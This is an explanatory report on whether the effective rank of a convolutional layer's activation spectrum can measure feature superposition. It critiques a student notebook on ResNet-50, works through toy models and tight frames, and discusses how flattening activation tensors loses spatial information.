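# Effective rank of layer activations as a measure of superposition in convolutional networks

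## What do superposition and effective rank mean?

A convolutional neural network processes an image layer by layer, and each layer turns its input into a new stack of grids of numbers. Researchers want to know how many distinct properties of the image, or features, a given layer represents, such as an edge at some angle, a patch of fur, or a wheel. One quick approach is to run many images through the network, record one layer's outputs, and measure how strongly they vary in each of several independent directions. The ordered list of those measurements is the layer's spectrum, and effective rank summarizes the spectrum as a count of significant directions. This report examines the claim that effective rank shows how many features the layer holds.

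In *Initial explorations*, a notebook from the self-guided online course *Unravelling Superposition*, Stringer (2024) trained ResNet-50, a 50-layer image classifier, for ten epochs on CIFAR-100 (60,000 small colour pictures in 100 classes). Stringer then counted how many entries of the spectrum it takes to cover 99 percent of the variance in each convolutional layer. The count was 59 for the first layer, which has 64 channels, and 27 for the last, which has 2,048. Stringer writes that this count, the effective rank, gives an idea of "how many 'effective features' the layer is representing".

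The notebook is less clear about what this implies for superposition, the storing of more features than a layer has dimensions. Stringer treats a high rank relative to the number of neurons as a sign of superposition, but a few lines later treats a large gap between the two numbers as a sign of it too, though a large gap means a low rank. He then concludes that a layer with a rank of 67 and 512 channels shows low superposition, despite the large gap. This is a student project, a runner-up for a prize on a 2024 AI alignment course, and it would be unfair to hold it to the standard of a research paper. But the confusion is easy to fall into, and resolving it requires some definitions.

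### Features, channels and directions

A convolutional layer slides a set of small filters over its input. Each filter produces one channel, a grid with a value at every position. The outputs for a batch of images form a block of numbers with four axes (images, channels, height, width), called the activation tensor. For 128 CIFAR images, the first layer of ResNet-50 produces a tensor of 128 × 64 × 16 × 16, a little over two million numbers. For each image and grid position, the tensor contains 64 numbers, one per channel. These 64 numbers form a vector, or a point in a space of 64 dimensions.

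A feature is a property of the input that the layer represents. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume et al., 2022) assumes that each feature corresponds to a direction in the layer's activation space. If "curve" is present with strength 0.8 and "fur" with strength 0.3, the activation vector is 0.8 times the curve direction plus 0.3 times the fur direction. The network may need a very complicated computation to find these strengths, but the activation vector has to be a weighted sum of the feature directions.

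The term "feature" is harder to define, which makes any count of features vague. Elhage and colleagues consider two definitions. Any function of the input is too broad, since "cat plus car" would qualify, and any property that humans understand is too narrow, since a network may find properties that humans have not. They settle on a property to which a sufficiently large network would reliably dedicate a neuron, and concede that this definition is slightly circular.

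A space of N dimensions has at most N mutually perpendicular directions. If a layer represents more than N features, some of their directions must overlap, and this is called superposition. *Math for AI safety* (2026) illustrates it with five features in a plane, whose directions point to the corners of a regular pentagon. The overlap causes interference between features. Neighbouring directions in the pentagon are 72 degrees apart, so an input that contains only one feature, at strength 1, also measures 0.31 along each neighbouring direction. Interference can be much weaker in high-dimensional spaces, because the number of almost perpendicular directions grows exponentially with the dimension.

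The survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) defines features as being in superposition only if they overlap and a single decoder can recover the value of every feature from the activation vector, to within a stated error. Without a condition like this, one could draw any number of arrows in the plane and call each one a feature.

Superposition is different from polysemanticity, though the two are often confused. A polysemantic neuron (in a convolutional layer, a polysemantic channel) responds to several unrelated features. AISafety.info's *What are polysemantic neurons?* gives the example of a neuron in a vision network that activates for cat faces, cat legs and the fronts of cars. Superposition makes some polysemantic neurons inevitable because there are more features than neurons, but neurons can also be polysemantic without superposition. Shi and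 colleagues take two features that lie along the axes of two neurons and rotate both directions by 45 degrees. Each neuron then responds to both features, but there is no superposition, because the directions are still perpendicular and rotating them back loses nothing.

### The toy model

Elhage and colleagues wanted to show that superposition really occurs in a trained network, which is hard to do when nobody knows the true features. So they made the features up. Their toy model starts from a vector $f$ of M feature values. Each value is zero with probability S, the sparsity, and otherwise falls at random between 0 and 1. A matrix $W$ squeezes the M values into N dimensions, with N smaller than M, and the same matrix, turned on its side, tries to rebuild them:

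$$x = Wf, \qquad f' = \mathrm{ReLU}(W^{T}x + b)$$

Each of the M columns of $W$ is the direction of one feature. The vector $b$ shifts the outputs up or down, and ReLU replaces every negative number with zero. Training adjusts $W$ and $b$ to reduce the squared difference between $f$ and $f'$, with more weight on features the experimenters mark as important.

With five features and two dimensions, the number of features the model keeps depends on how sparse they are. When they are dense, it keeps only the two most important, in perpendicular directions. At 80 percent sparsity it keeps four, as two pairs, with the features in each pair pointing in opposite directions. At 90 percent it keeps all five, with their directions forming a pentagon. Without the ReLU, the model keeps only the most important features, one per dimension, at any level of sparsity, much as principal component analysis would.

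Superposition helps only when features are sparse and the decoder is nonlinear. Shi and colleagues show this in the smallest case, two features in one dimension, where each feature is either on or off and is on with probability p. Both are stored as a single number, $x = f_1 - f_2$. Applying the ReLU to $x$ recovers the first feature, and applying it to $-x$ recovers the second, unless both are on at once. In that case they cancel, and the decoder returns two zeros. If p is 5 percent, this happens once in 400 inputs, and the decoder accounts for about 95 percent of the variance of each feature. Without the ReLU, a decoder accounts for exactly half, however rare the features are.

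Features in the toy model can be counted directly from $W$. A feature's column has length about 1 if the model has learned the feature and about 0 if it has dropped it, so the sum of the squared lengths roughly equals the number of features learned. In a larger run with 400 features and 30 dimensions, Elhage and colleagues divided the number of dimensions by this sum and found that the ratio tends to stay at 1 or at one half. At one half, each dimension holds two features that point in opposite directions. *Emergent phases of superposition* (2026) similarly counts features by applying a formula to the column lengths. The features can all be perpendicular if this count is no larger than the number of dimensions, but otherwise they have to overlap.

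No such matrix is available for a trained ResNet, and Elhage and colleagues wrote that it was "very unclear what to generalize to real networks". Confidence has grown since, and Klindt, O'Neill and colleagues (2026), in *A unifying framework from neural superposition to sparse interpretable codes*, write of "ample evidence" that neural networks encode features in superposition. That evidence doesn't establish how much superposition a particular layer has, which the spectrum is used to estimate.

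### From a cloud of points to a spectrum

A layer's activation vectors can be pictured as a cloud of points, shifted so that its average lies at the origin. The first principal component is the direction in which the points spread most widely. The variance in that direction is the average squared distance from the origin, measured along it. Each later component is the direction of widest spread among those perpendicular to all the earlier ones. A layer with C channels has C principal components, with C variances in descending order.

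The principal components are usually computed together from the covariance matrix, a table with C rows and C columns that records how each pair of channels varies together. They are the matrix's eigenvectors, the directions that it stretches without turning, and the variances along them are its eigenvalues, the amounts of stretch. Another method decomposes the table of activation vectors directly, which gives singular values, usually written $\sigma$. With n activation vectors and the average already subtracted, each singular value relates to the matching variance $\lambda$ by $\sigma^2 = n\lambda$. The two lists carry the same information, but singular values behave like lengths and variances like squared lengths, which will matter shortly.

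The C variances add up to the total variance of the layer. Each component's share of that total is the variance it explains.

The ordinary rank of a matrix is the number of its nonzero singular values. Boston University's course notes *SVD* show that low rank can save storage, because an m by n table of rank k can be written as the product of two thin tables that together hold only k(m + n) numbers. Ordinary rank is close to useless for activations, though, because a trace of noise in every direction makes every singular value positive, so the rank equals the number of channels. *The Effective Rank* (Roy and Vetterli, 2007) gives the example of two quantities that are almost perfectly correlated. Their covariance matrix has rank two, but nearly all the variation lies along one line, so a sensible measure should give a value slightly above one.

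### Three definitions of effective rank

Several measures do roughly that, and authors use "effective rank" for more than one of them.

The cutoff count is the smallest number of principal components whose variances add up to at least a chosen share of the total, commonly 99 percent. The figures printed by Stringer's notebook are one lower than this, because the code counts only the components at which the running total is still below 99 percent and leaves out the one that reaches it.

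The participation ratio is the square of the summed variances divided by the sum of the squared variances:

$$\mathrm{PR} = \frac{(\lambda_1 + \dots + \lambda_C)^2}{\lambda_1^2 + \dots + \lambda_C^2}$$

Effective rank can be computed without choosing a threshold. It equals k when k variances are equal and the rest are zero, and it approaches 1 when one variance is much larger than the others.

Roy and Vetterli proposed the entropy rank. They were working on signal processing problems in which one tunes parameters until a matrix loses rank, and since ordinary rank moves in whole steps, standard optimisation methods cannot push it down gradually. Their replacement divides each singular value by the sum of all of them, giving shares $p_k$, and takes the exponential of the Shannon entropy of those shares:

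$$p_k = \frac{\sigma_k}{\sigma_1 + \dots + \sigma_C}, \qquad \mathrm{erank} = \exp\Big(-\sum_k p_k \ln p_k\Big)$$

Entropy measures how evenly something is spread out. The effective rank is at least 1 and at most the ordinary rank, which it reaches only when all the nonzero singular values are equal.

Suppose a layer has four channels with variances 8, 1, 0.9 and 0.1, which sum to 10. The singular values below omit the common factor of √n, which cancels when we compute shares.

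| Component | Variance | Running share of variance | Singular value | Share of singular values |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 | 80% | 2.83 | 55.5% |
| 2 | 1 | 90% | 1.00 | 19.6% |
| 3 | 0.9 | 99% | 0.95 | 18.6% |
| 4 | 0.1 | 100% | 0.32 | 6.2% |

The running total reaches 99 percent at the third component, so the cutoff count is 3. The participation ratio is 100 divided by 65.82 (64 + 1 + 0.81 + 0.01), or about 1.5. The shares in the last column have an entropy of about 1.13, which gives an entropy rank of about 3.1.

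The same four variances can therefore give an effective rank of about 1.5 or 3, depending on the measure. The participation ratio is low because it squares the variances, which makes the 8 dominate the others. Taking square roots gives the weak components more weight, because the largest singular value is only about 9 times the smallest, while the largest variance is 80 times the smallest. The cutoff count ignores how the variance is divided among the components it includes. If the variances were 3.3, 3.3, 3.3 and 0.1, the count would still be 3, but the participation ratio would double to about 3.1.

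The entropy rank also depends on which matrix the formula is applied to. Using the covariance matrix instead of the activation matrix gives shares of variance (80, 10, 9 and 1 percent) and an effective rank of about 2.0. Both calculations follow Roy and Vetterli's definition, and their own two-variable illustration uses a covariance matrix. Readers therefore need to know which matrix was used to interpret a published "effective rank".

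The three measures disagree, but all of them depend only on the spectrum. Rotating the cloud of points leaves the spectrum unchanged, so none of them can detect polysemanticity that comes from rotated features. They also count dimensions, so they cannot exceed the number of channels. Bereska, Tzifa-Kratira and colleagues (2025) point out in *Superposition as Lossy Compression* that effective rank and the participation ratio quantify significant dimensions but do not directly measure how many features share a neuron. *Superposition in Graph Neural Networks* (2025) uses the entropy rank in a way that better suits a count of dimensions. It divides the number of feature vectors, which is known independently, by their entropy rank to get the number of features per dimension in use.

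### Why people use it anyway

Finding that feature count takes the most work. One method is to train a probe, a simple classifier trained to detect a concept from the activations, but someone must first name the concept and label examples of it. Another is to train a sparse autoencoder, a second network that learns a large dictionary of directions and rebuilds each activation from a few of them, but every layer needs a separate training run, with settings to choose. Effective rank needs no labels or trained dictionary. It is computed from a batch of images with one standard matrix decomposition, and the result is a single number that is easy to plot across layers. Stringer computed it for all 53 convolutional layers of ResNet-50 with one short function, without having to decide what counts as a feature.

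## Can effective rank show that a layer holds more features than channels?

If a layer's activation vectors form the columns of a matrix, each of the layer's N channels has one row. The rank of a matrix is the number of linearly independent rows, so this matrix has rank at most N, no matter how many images the network processes. The cutoff count, the participation ratio and the entropy rank never exceed the ordinary rank, so they are also at most N. For a layer with 64 channels, all three measures would be at most 64, whether the layer held 64 features or 6,400.

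*What Cohort INRs Encode and Where to Freeze Them* (2026) gives this limit as a reason to use sparse autoencoders instead. Its autoencoders learn 4,096 directions for each layer.

The toy model shows why superposition need not produce any other sign in the spectrum, such as an effective rank close to N.

### What the covariance keeps

In the toy model, the activation vector is $x = Wf$, where $f$ holds the M feature values and the columns of $W$ are the feature directions. The covariance matrix of the activations is then

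$$\mathrm{Cov}(x) = W\,\mathrm{Cov}(f)\,W^{T}$$

Suppose the features are independent and all follow the same distribution. Then $\mathrm{Cov}(f)$ is the identity matrix multiplied by the variance $v$ of a single feature, which leaves

$$\mathrm{Cov}(x) = v\,WW^{T}$$

A feature that is zero 90 percent of the time and otherwise uniformly distributed between 0 and 1 has a variance of about 0.031. Changing the sparsity changes this variance but not $WW^{T}$. For a given $W$, sparsity therefore scales the whole spectrum without changing its shape, even though sparsity is what makes superposition worthwhile.

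The eigenvalues of $WW^{T}$ add up to the sum of the squared lengths of the feature directions, which is M if all M directions have length 1. If the directions also spread evenly through the space, each of the N eigenvalues equals M/N. This arrangement, called a tight frame, exists for every M ≥ N, so a flat spectrum is compatible with any number of features from N upwards.

Two dimensions are enough to see this. Two features along the two axes give a $WW^{T}$ equal to the identity matrix, with eigenvalues 1 and 1. The other case is the pentagon that Elhage and colleagues found, which Shi and colleagues identify as a tight frame. Its five directions lie at 0, 72, 144, 216 and 288 degrees. The squared horizontal components are 1, 0.10, 0.65, 0.65 and 0.10, which add up to 2.5. The squared vertical components are 0, 0.90, 0.35, 0.35 and 0.90, which also add up to 2.5. The products of horizontal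 and vertical components cancel, so

$$WW^{T} = \begin{pmatrix} 2.5 & 0 \\ 0 & 2.5 \end{pmatrix}$$

Both cases have two equal eigenvalues, so each component explains half the variance and all three effective ranks equal 2, whether the layer holds two features without superposition or five with it.

The eigenvalues do differ in size. The pentagon's are both 2.5, the number of features per dimension, and they add up to 5, the number of features. This is the same sum of squared lengths that Elhage and colleagues use to count features when they know $W$. But the sum counts features only if every direction has length 1 and one knows the variance of a feature. Neither holds in a trained network, where a total variance of 5 could come from five features with variance 1 or two with variance 2.5. The effective ranks don't use the total anyway, since they depend only on each component's share of it.

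Knowing M would not help much either, because many different sets of feature directions produce the same covariance matrix. If $Q$ is any rotation of the M-dimensional space of feature values, replacing $W$ with $WQ$ leaves $WW^{T}$ unchanged, because $QQ^{T}$ is the identity.

### Four layers with 100 channels

A layer's effective rank can be high or low whether or not it has superposition. In the four layers below, the features are independent, equally variable and sparse, and every feature direction has length 1.

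| Features | Arrangement | Participation ratio | Do directions overlap? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | Perpendicular | 100 | No |
| 400 | Spread evenly over all 100 dimensions | 100 | Yes |
| 5 | Perpendicular | 5 | No |
| 20 | Spread evenly over 5 dimensions | 5 | Yes |

The entropy rank gives the same values. The 99 percent cutoff count is 99 for the first two layers, because 99 equal components explain 99 percent of the variance, and 5 for the other two. So both readings in Stringer's notebook are invalid, because neither a high rank nor a low one implies superposition.

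The last layer has 20 features and 100 channels, so it does not hold more features than channels. But the features occupy only 5 of the 100 dimensions, so they cannot all be perpendicular. Under Shi and colleagues' definition, the features are in superposition if one decoder can recover all 20, even though they do not outnumber the channels. *Superposition in Graph Neural Networks* also counts features per dimension in use, so its index would be 4 for this layer whether it had 100 channels or 1,000.

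Features packed into so few dimensions overlap heavily. Shi and colleagues give a lower bound on the total squared overlap between unit-length directions, which is M(M − N)/N for M directions in N dimensions. Evenly spread directions reach this bound. For 20 features in 5 dimensions, the typical overlap between two features is then about 0.40. For 400 features in 100 dimensions, the same ratio, it is only 0.09. The 20 features would have to be very sparse for a decoder to separate them.

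Training might not produce this layer, because the 95 unused dimensions could relieve the overlap. In *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation*, Bal (2026) trained toy models with 20 features and 20 dimensions, and every feature eventually ended up with its own dimension at every sparsity tested. At 99 percent sparsity, about 82 percent of the features still overlapped after 1,500 training steps, and the overlap disappeared only with 8,000 steps.

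Features might also share a small space for other reasons. Ivanov, Oozeer and colleagues (2026), in *Spectral Superposition*, suggest that a network might place the days of the week in a shared subspace because it needs to represent their order and their cycle. Shi and colleagues also describe toy models in which several features settle on the same neuron by chance at initialisation, and regularisation then keeps them there even though there is room for them elsewhere. So the last row of the table is unusual, but we can't rule it out for a real layer just because the layer has plenty of channels.

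### A Gaussian with the same spectrum

The pentagon also shows that the covariance matrix leaves out the shape of the cloud of activations. If each of the five features is absent 90 percent of the time, 59 percent of inputs contain no feature and land at the origin. Another 33 percent contain exactly one feature and land on one of five rays. The remaining 8 percent contain two or more features and land elsewhere. The cloud looks like a star with five arms.

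A round Gaussian cloud can have the same covariance matrix as the star, and hence the same spectrum and effective ranks. But it has no arms, and rotating it changes nothing, so no direction stands out as a feature. For any layer, there is a Gaussian distribution with the same covariance matrix, so any measure that depends only on the covariance gives the same result for the layer and for a structureless cloud.

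Statistics that go beyond the covariance, such as kurtosis, can separate the two. Kurtosis is the average fourth power of the distance from the mean along some direction, divided by the square of the variance along that direction. It is 3 in every direction for a Gaussian, and larger for distributions with many values near zero and a few far away. The values below are for features that are absent 90 percent of the time.

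| Cloud in two dimensions | Shares of variance | Kurtosis along a direction |
|---|---|---|
| Gaussian | 50%, 50% | 3 |
| Five features in a pentagon | 50%, 50% | 7.0 |
| Two perpendicular features | 50%, 50% | 9.6 to 16.3 |

The pentagon has lower kurtosis than the two perpendicular features because every direction through it mixes several independent features, and sums of independent quantities tend towards a Gaussian. Elhage and colleagues note this effect for sparse variables in superposition. It makes a simple test difficult, because the more features a layer packs into each dimension, the more its activations resemble the Gaussian that the test would have to distinguish them from.

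Signal processing has long studied a version of this problem, called independent component analysis. A set of sensors records mixtures of independent sources, such as people talking in a room, and the goal is to recover the mixing matrix, which plays the role of $W$. *Identifiability of overcomplete independent component analysis* (2024) covers the case of more sources than sensors, where the matrix may still be recoverable even though inverting it no longer recovers the sources. The method uses cumulants, a series of statistics that starts with the mean and covariance and continues to higher orders. For a Gaussian, all cumulants above the second order are zero. The approach goes back at least to 1991, when Cardoso published a fourth-order method for finding "more sources than sensors", which *Identifiable but Hard to Estimate* (2026) cites.

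Activations can therefore contain enough information to reveal more features than channels, at least if the features are independent and not Gaussian, but the spectrum does not preserve that information. The features of a real network may not be independent enough for these methods, and in 2022 Elhage and colleagues listed a statistical test for superposition as an open question.

*Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (2025) reports a similar comparison, using sparse autoencoders trained on toy data generated from known sparse features and on Gaussian data with the same mean and standard deviation. As the argument above predicts, the autoencoders needed far less activity in their dictionaries for the toy data at any given level of explained variance. The paper does not say that the Gaussian data matched the full covariance matrix, so part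 of the gap could come from differences that a spectrum would also show.

Passing both datasets through a small two-layer network with random weights removed most of the gap, and even the Gaussian data came out looking sparse. Most layers of a convolutional network receive inputs that have already gone through several rounds of weights and ReLUs, so sparse-looking activations don't prove that the data has sparse features. The gap was also smaller for real word vectors than for the toy data.

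Linear measures on raw activations can also make identical features look different. In *Similarity of Neural Network Representations in Superposition* (2026), two simulated networks store the same sparse features using different matrices. Their raw activations appear less similar than the features are, and sparse autoencoders recover part of the lost similarity.

### Rank as a lower bound

If $x = Wf$ exactly, the rank of a layer's activations is a lower bound on M, the number of features the layer represents. Every activation vector is then a weighted sum of the M columns of $W$, which span at most M dimensions. No effective rank exceeds the ordinary rank, so each effective rank is also a lower bound. The features need not be independent or equally variable. On this model, the last layer of Stringer's ResNet, with a corrected cutoff count of 28, would need at least 28 features.

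The bound can be very loose. It gives 2 for the pentagon and would still give 2 if the plane held a thousand features. It can also be loose without superposition. If five of 100 perpendicular features each have 10,000 times the variance of each of the others, the first five components explain 99.8 percent of the variance, so the cutoff count is 5.

The ordinary rank equals the number of features only if the feature directions are linearly independent, which is possible only if there are no more features than channels. Using the rank as a count of features therefore assumes that the layer holds no more features than channels.

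The model also has to be exact, and real layers are noisy. Shi and colleagues add a term $\xi$ for noise and anything else the features fail to explain, so that $x = Wf + \xi$. Noise in every channel raises the ordinary rank to N, but its effect on effective rank depends on the definition. If each feature in the layer with five perpendicular features in 100 channels has a variance of 1, and every channel has added noise with a variance of 0.003, the total variance is 5.3. The first five components explain 94.6 percent of it. Reaching 99 percent takes another 78 components of pure noise, so the cutoff count jumps from 5 to 83, while the participation ratio rises only to about 5.6. Both exceed the true number of features, so neither is a lower bound on it.

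Nonlinearity breaks the bound even without noise. Suppose a layer represents the orientation of an edge as a position on a circle. Orientation is a single property, but a circle extends equally in two dimensions, so all three effective ranks equal 2. Or suppose each of 64 channels responds to the same property but switches on at a different strength. As the property grows stronger, the activation vector follows a path that bends into a new dimension each time another channel switches on, and the ordinary rank reaches 64. The effective rank would be lower, because the channels vary together. Counting each bend as a separate feature would save the bound, but we could then infer little from it about how many properties the layer represents. Shi and colleagues cite evidence of similar representations in language models, with quantities that vary along curves and concepts that span several dimensions.

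### Spectra of known feature directions

Spectral methods can reveal much more when the feature directions are known. Ivanov and colleagues study the matrix $F = WW^{T}$, which they call the frame operator. This matrix also appears in the covariance above, but they compute it directly from $W$, so they know its scale and can check where each feature lies.

Their main example has five features in three dimensions. Rock, paper and scissors form a triangle in a plane, while heads and tails point in opposite directions along a perpendicular axis. The eigenvalues of $F$ are 1.5 and 1.5 for the plane and 2 for the axis. Each eigenvalue is the number of features per dimension in its part of the space, since three features share the plane's two dimensions and two share the axis. The eigenvalues add up to 5, the number of features. Their participation ratio is about 2.9, because it measures only how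 evenly they divide the total.

Ivanov and colleagues also calculate what fraction of each feature's squared length lies in each eigenspace (the set of directions that share an eigenvalue). Features in different eigenspaces cannot interfere. In the example, rock overlaps with paper and scissors but not with heads. The activation spectrum does not contain this information about individual features.

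They trained 3,200 toy models to see how the models arrange their features. Each model had 1,024 features, with widths from 16 to 512 and sparsities from 0 to 99 percent. They then measured each feature's dimensionality, as defined by Elhage and colleagues. It is 1 for a feature that has a dimension to itself, and one half for each of two features that share a dimension by pointing in opposite directions. In these models, the dimensionalities added up to roughly the width. Ivanov and colleagues prove that if the total equals the width exactly, every feature lies in a single eigenspace and the features within each eigenspace form a tight frame. The even spreading assumed in the calculations above is therefore close to what these models learn, at least within each eigenspace.

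The match is weakest at high sparsity, where superposition is strongest and a few features spread across several eigenspaces. Ivanov and colleagues verified the result only in toy models.

A feature's dimensionality has to be read together with the length of its direction. Bal trained a model with 160 features in 20 dimensions at 99 percent sparsity. The model represented all 160, with an average squared length of about 1.40, but each had a dimensionality of only about 0.08. That is below 0.1, Bal's threshold for features the model might have dropped. Part of this mismatch comes from Bal's printed formula, which omits a normalisation from the original definition. Under the original, 160 features that share 20 dimensions equally would each have a dimensionality of 0.125, just above the threshold.

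A count that can exceed the width comes from *Emergent phases of superposition*, which applies the participation ratio to the lengths of the feature directions:

$$r = \frac{\left(\sum_i \lVert w_i \rVert^2\right)^2}{\sum_i \lVert w_i \rVert^4}$$

If k directions have equal length and the rest are zero, r equals k. With M features, r ranges from 1 to M, regardless of how many dimensions the features occupy. The formula is the same as for the participation ratio of a spectrum, but its input has one entry per feature instead of one per dimension.

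The two ratios are closely related. For independent features with equal variance, the participation ratio of the activation spectrum can also be written in terms of the feature directions:

$$\mathrm{PR} = \frac{\left(\sum_i \lVert w_i \rVert^2\right)^2}{\sum_i \lVert w_i \rVert^4 + \sum_{i \neq j} (w_i \cdot w_j)^2}$$

The two ratios differ only in the last term, the total squared overlap between features. When all the directions are perpendicular, this term is zero and the ratios are equal. For the pentagon it is 7.5, so PR = 25/12.5 = 2, while r = 25/5 = 5. The overlap lowers the participation ratio of the activations to at most the number of dimensions, and its size can't be calculated without $W$.

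The toy models in *Emergent phases of superposition* have 10,000 features, of which 50 are active on average. At every width tested, r exceeds the width, which the participation ratio of the activations can never do. In narrow models, the features split into two groups, one with directions of substantial length and one with directions of almost no length, although all the features are statistically identical. In wide enough models, every feature gets a direction of nearly the same length and r reaches 10,000.

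The paper also shows why superposition is always beneficial here. Once every dimension holds a feature, storing another in the direction opposite an existing one brings a benefit proportional to p, the probability that a feature is active, and a harm proportional to only p².

r counts feature vectors with appreciable length, so two features that point in exactly the same direction would count as two, although no decoder could tell them apart. Computing r also requires the matrix $W$, which is not available for a trained ResNet. The weights of a convolutional layer cannot replace $W$, because they describe how the layer combines its input channels, and those channels may themselves be mixtures of features.

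## What is lost when a convolutional layer's activations are flattened into a matrix?

The limit of one dimension per channel depends on how the activations are arranged. Singular value decomposition works on a matrix, which has two axes, but the activation tensor has four: images (B), channels (C), height (H) and width (W). The limit applies when the matrix has one row for each channel and one column for each position in each image. The table shows this arrangement and four others, with sizes for the first layer of Stringer's ResNet-50 and a batch of 128 images (B = 128, C = 64, H = W = 16).

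| Matrix | Shape | Size here | Maximum rank here | Question it addresses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Channel matrix | C × BHW | 64 × 32,768 | 64 | In how many directions do the activation vectors at single positions vary? |
| Image matrix | B × CHW | 128 × 16,384 | 128 | In how many directions does the layer's whole output vary between images? |
| Single-image matrix | C × HW, one per image | 64 × 256 | 64 | In how many directions do the vectors vary within one picture? |
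| Averaged matrix | B × C | 128 × 64 | 64 | In how many directions do the average channel levels vary between images? |
| Patch matrix (3 × 3) | 9C × B(H−2)(W−2) | 576 × 25,088 | 576 | In how many directions do small neighbourhoods vary? |

A matrix's maximum rank is the smaller of its two dimensions. Subtracting the average lowers the image matrix's maximum rank to 127 and does not change the maximum for the other matrices. Building the channel matrix requires moving the channel axis to the front before reshaping, or the rows will mix images and channels.

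The averaged matrix records how strongly each channel responded to an image, but not where in the image it responded. *Breaking the Curse of Dimensionality in Deep Neural Networks* (2023) notes that summing over positions in this way is enough to make a representation invariant to translation.

For small images, the choice of matrix matters less in deeper layers. After its first layer, the standard ResNet-50 halves the grid's height and width four more times, from 16 by 16 to a single position. At that point the channel, image and averaged matrices all contain the same numbers. In a plot of the channel matrix's effective rank against depth, each image therefore contributes 256 columns at the first layer and one column at the last.

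### Shuffling the positions

Call the channel matrix $A$. Moving the activation vectors to different positions reorders its columns, which is the same as multiplying $A$ on the right by a permutation matrix $P$ (a single 1 in each row and column, and zeros elsewhere). Since $PP^{T}$ is the identity,

$$(AP)(AP)^{T} = A\,PP^{T}A^{T} = AA^{T}$$

Shuffling the columns of $A$ doesn't change $AA^{T}$, so it doesn't change the singular values of $A$, which are the square roots of the eigenvalues of $AA^{T}$. This is still true after subtracting the average column, because the average doesn't depend on the order of the columns.

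The proof covers any shuffle that keeps the C values at a position together. The shuffle can differ between images, and it can move vectors from one image to another. The proof does not cover shuffling each channel separately, because that changes which channels are active at the same position.

The spectrum of the channel matrix therefore depends on which activation vectors occur and how often, but not on where they occur. Suppose a layer has one channel for vertical edges and one for horizontal edges, each active at 10 percent of positions, and vertical edges fall independently from one position to the next. In one set of pictures, every vertical edge has a horizontal edge immediately to its right, so the two form a corner. In another set, the vertical and horizontal edges fall independently of each other. If we ignore the borders of the grid, the two channels are uncorrelated at any single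 position in both sets. Both sets therefore have two equal variances and a participation ratio of 2, although the second has corners only by chance.

If a channel already detected corners, it would be active at 10 percent of positions in the first set and 1 percent in the second, so the spectra would differ. Convolutional networks do have such channels, since each filter combines values from a neighbourhood of its input. But corners that only a later layer detects do not affect the current layer's channel matrix.

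The image matrix loses less of the spatial arrangement. Shuffling the positions differently in each image would change the matrix's singular values, because each column is one channel at one fixed position. Applying the same shuffle to every image only reorders the columns, which leaves the singular values unchanged by the proof above with rows and columns exchanged. The image matrix therefore preserves whether two images match at the same position, but not which positions are neighbours.

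In *Generalized Shape Metrics on Neural Representations*, Williams, Kornblith and colleagues (2021) demonstrate this loss with stacked images of handwritten digits. They measure the distance between two representations by rotating one cloud of points to fit the other as closely as possible. If the rotation is allowed to mix all channel-position pairs, scrambled digits count as equivalent to intact ones.

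### One detector in sixteen places

The image matrix can also have a high rank when the layer detects only one feature. Suppose a layer has a single channel that detects wheels on a 4 by 4 grid. Every picture contains one wheel, and the channel outputs 1 at the wheel's position and 0 at the other 15.

The channel matrix has one row, so its rank is 1. In the image matrix, each image is a row with a single 1 in one of 16 columns. If wheels appear in all 16 positions, 16 of the rows are linearly independent, so the rank is 16. Subtracting the average row lowers the rank to 15, because every row sums to 1. If all 16 positions are equally common, the 15 remaining variances are equal and the participation ratio is also 15.

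Here one channel holds one feature, so there is no superposition. The image matrix treats every channel-position pair as a separate neuron, so its effective rank can be as high as CHW (or the number of images, if that is smaller). An effective rank above C in this matrix is therefore not evidence that a layer holds more features than channels.

The averaged matrix has the opposite problem. The wheel's average activation is 1/16 in every picture, so it has no variance and contributes nothing to the spectrum. It would contribute if some pictures had no wheel or had several.

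Whether 16 is the wrong answer depends on what one wants to count. A later layer that reads each position separately could respond differently to a wheel in the top left corner and a wheel in the bottom right. For that layer, the wheel's position is information and takes up dimensions. But if one wants to count the kinds of thing the convolutional layer detects, the answer should be 1.

### Positions as samples

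The channel matrix gives that answer because it treats every position as another sample of the same C variables. Garg, Panda and Roy (2019) justify this in *A Low Effort Approach to Structured CNN Design Using PCA* by pointing out that all the filters act on the same input patch at a given position. Each position is therefore one joint measurement of all the filters, and a batch supplies B × H × W measurements. They recommend roughly 100 or more samples per filter, and the 128 images in the table supply 512.

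Garg and colleagues wanted to find redundant filters so that they could train a network with fewer filters. The channel matrix suits this purpose because a filter is the same at every position.

In *Feature Space Saturation during Training*, Richter, Shenk and colleagues (2021) use the same arrangement to compute layer saturation, the cutoff count divided by the number of channels. They write that "no information is lost" with this strategy. The matrix does contain every activation, but the covariance between channels, which they compute next, is the same however the positions are shuffled.

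The loss affects the number of components more than the components themselves. Richter and colleagues also project a layer's activations onto its leading components, using a 1 × 1 convolution that treats each position separately. Each projected vector keeps its position, so two edges that met in a corner still meet there if the projection preserves both edges.

Sparse autoencoders involve the same choice. Bereska and colleagues define their count of effective features for a matrix of neurons by samples, and they apply it to convolutional networks, including a ResNet-18. If each position is a sample, the neurons are the C channels and the autoencoder learns one dictionary for all positions. If each image is a sample, there are CHW neurons, and the dictionary might need separate entries for a wheel at each position.

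Treating positions as samples assumes that a feature has the same direction wherever it occurs. Convolution makes this plausible, because it applies the same filters at every position and shifting the input shifts the output. Williams and colleagues state this shift property for filters that move one position at a time on a grid whose edges wrap around. Real networks usually pad the edges with zeros instead, so a direction may represent something slightly different near the border.

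It also assumes that each feature is present in the activation vector at a single position. A feature spread over several positions, like the corner above, has no direction of its own.

Flattening also makes large things contribute more to the spectrum than small ones. Suppose every picture has grass at 128 of its 256 positions and an eye at 2, and each has its own channel that outputs 1 where it is present and 0 elsewhere. The grass channel's variance is 0.25, about 32 times the eye channel's variance of about 0.008. The eye therefore contributes little to the spectrum, even though it may matter far more for recognising the animal.

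### How SVCCA and its successors flattened the tensor

Much of the practice in this area comes from work on comparing networks. *SVCCA* (Raghu, Gilmer and colleagues, 2017) represents each neuron by its list of responses to a dataset. It keeps enough of each layer's leading singular directions to explain 99 percent of the variance. It then applies canonical correlation analysis, which looks for weighted sums of one layer's directions that correlate as strongly as possible with weighted sums of another layer's.

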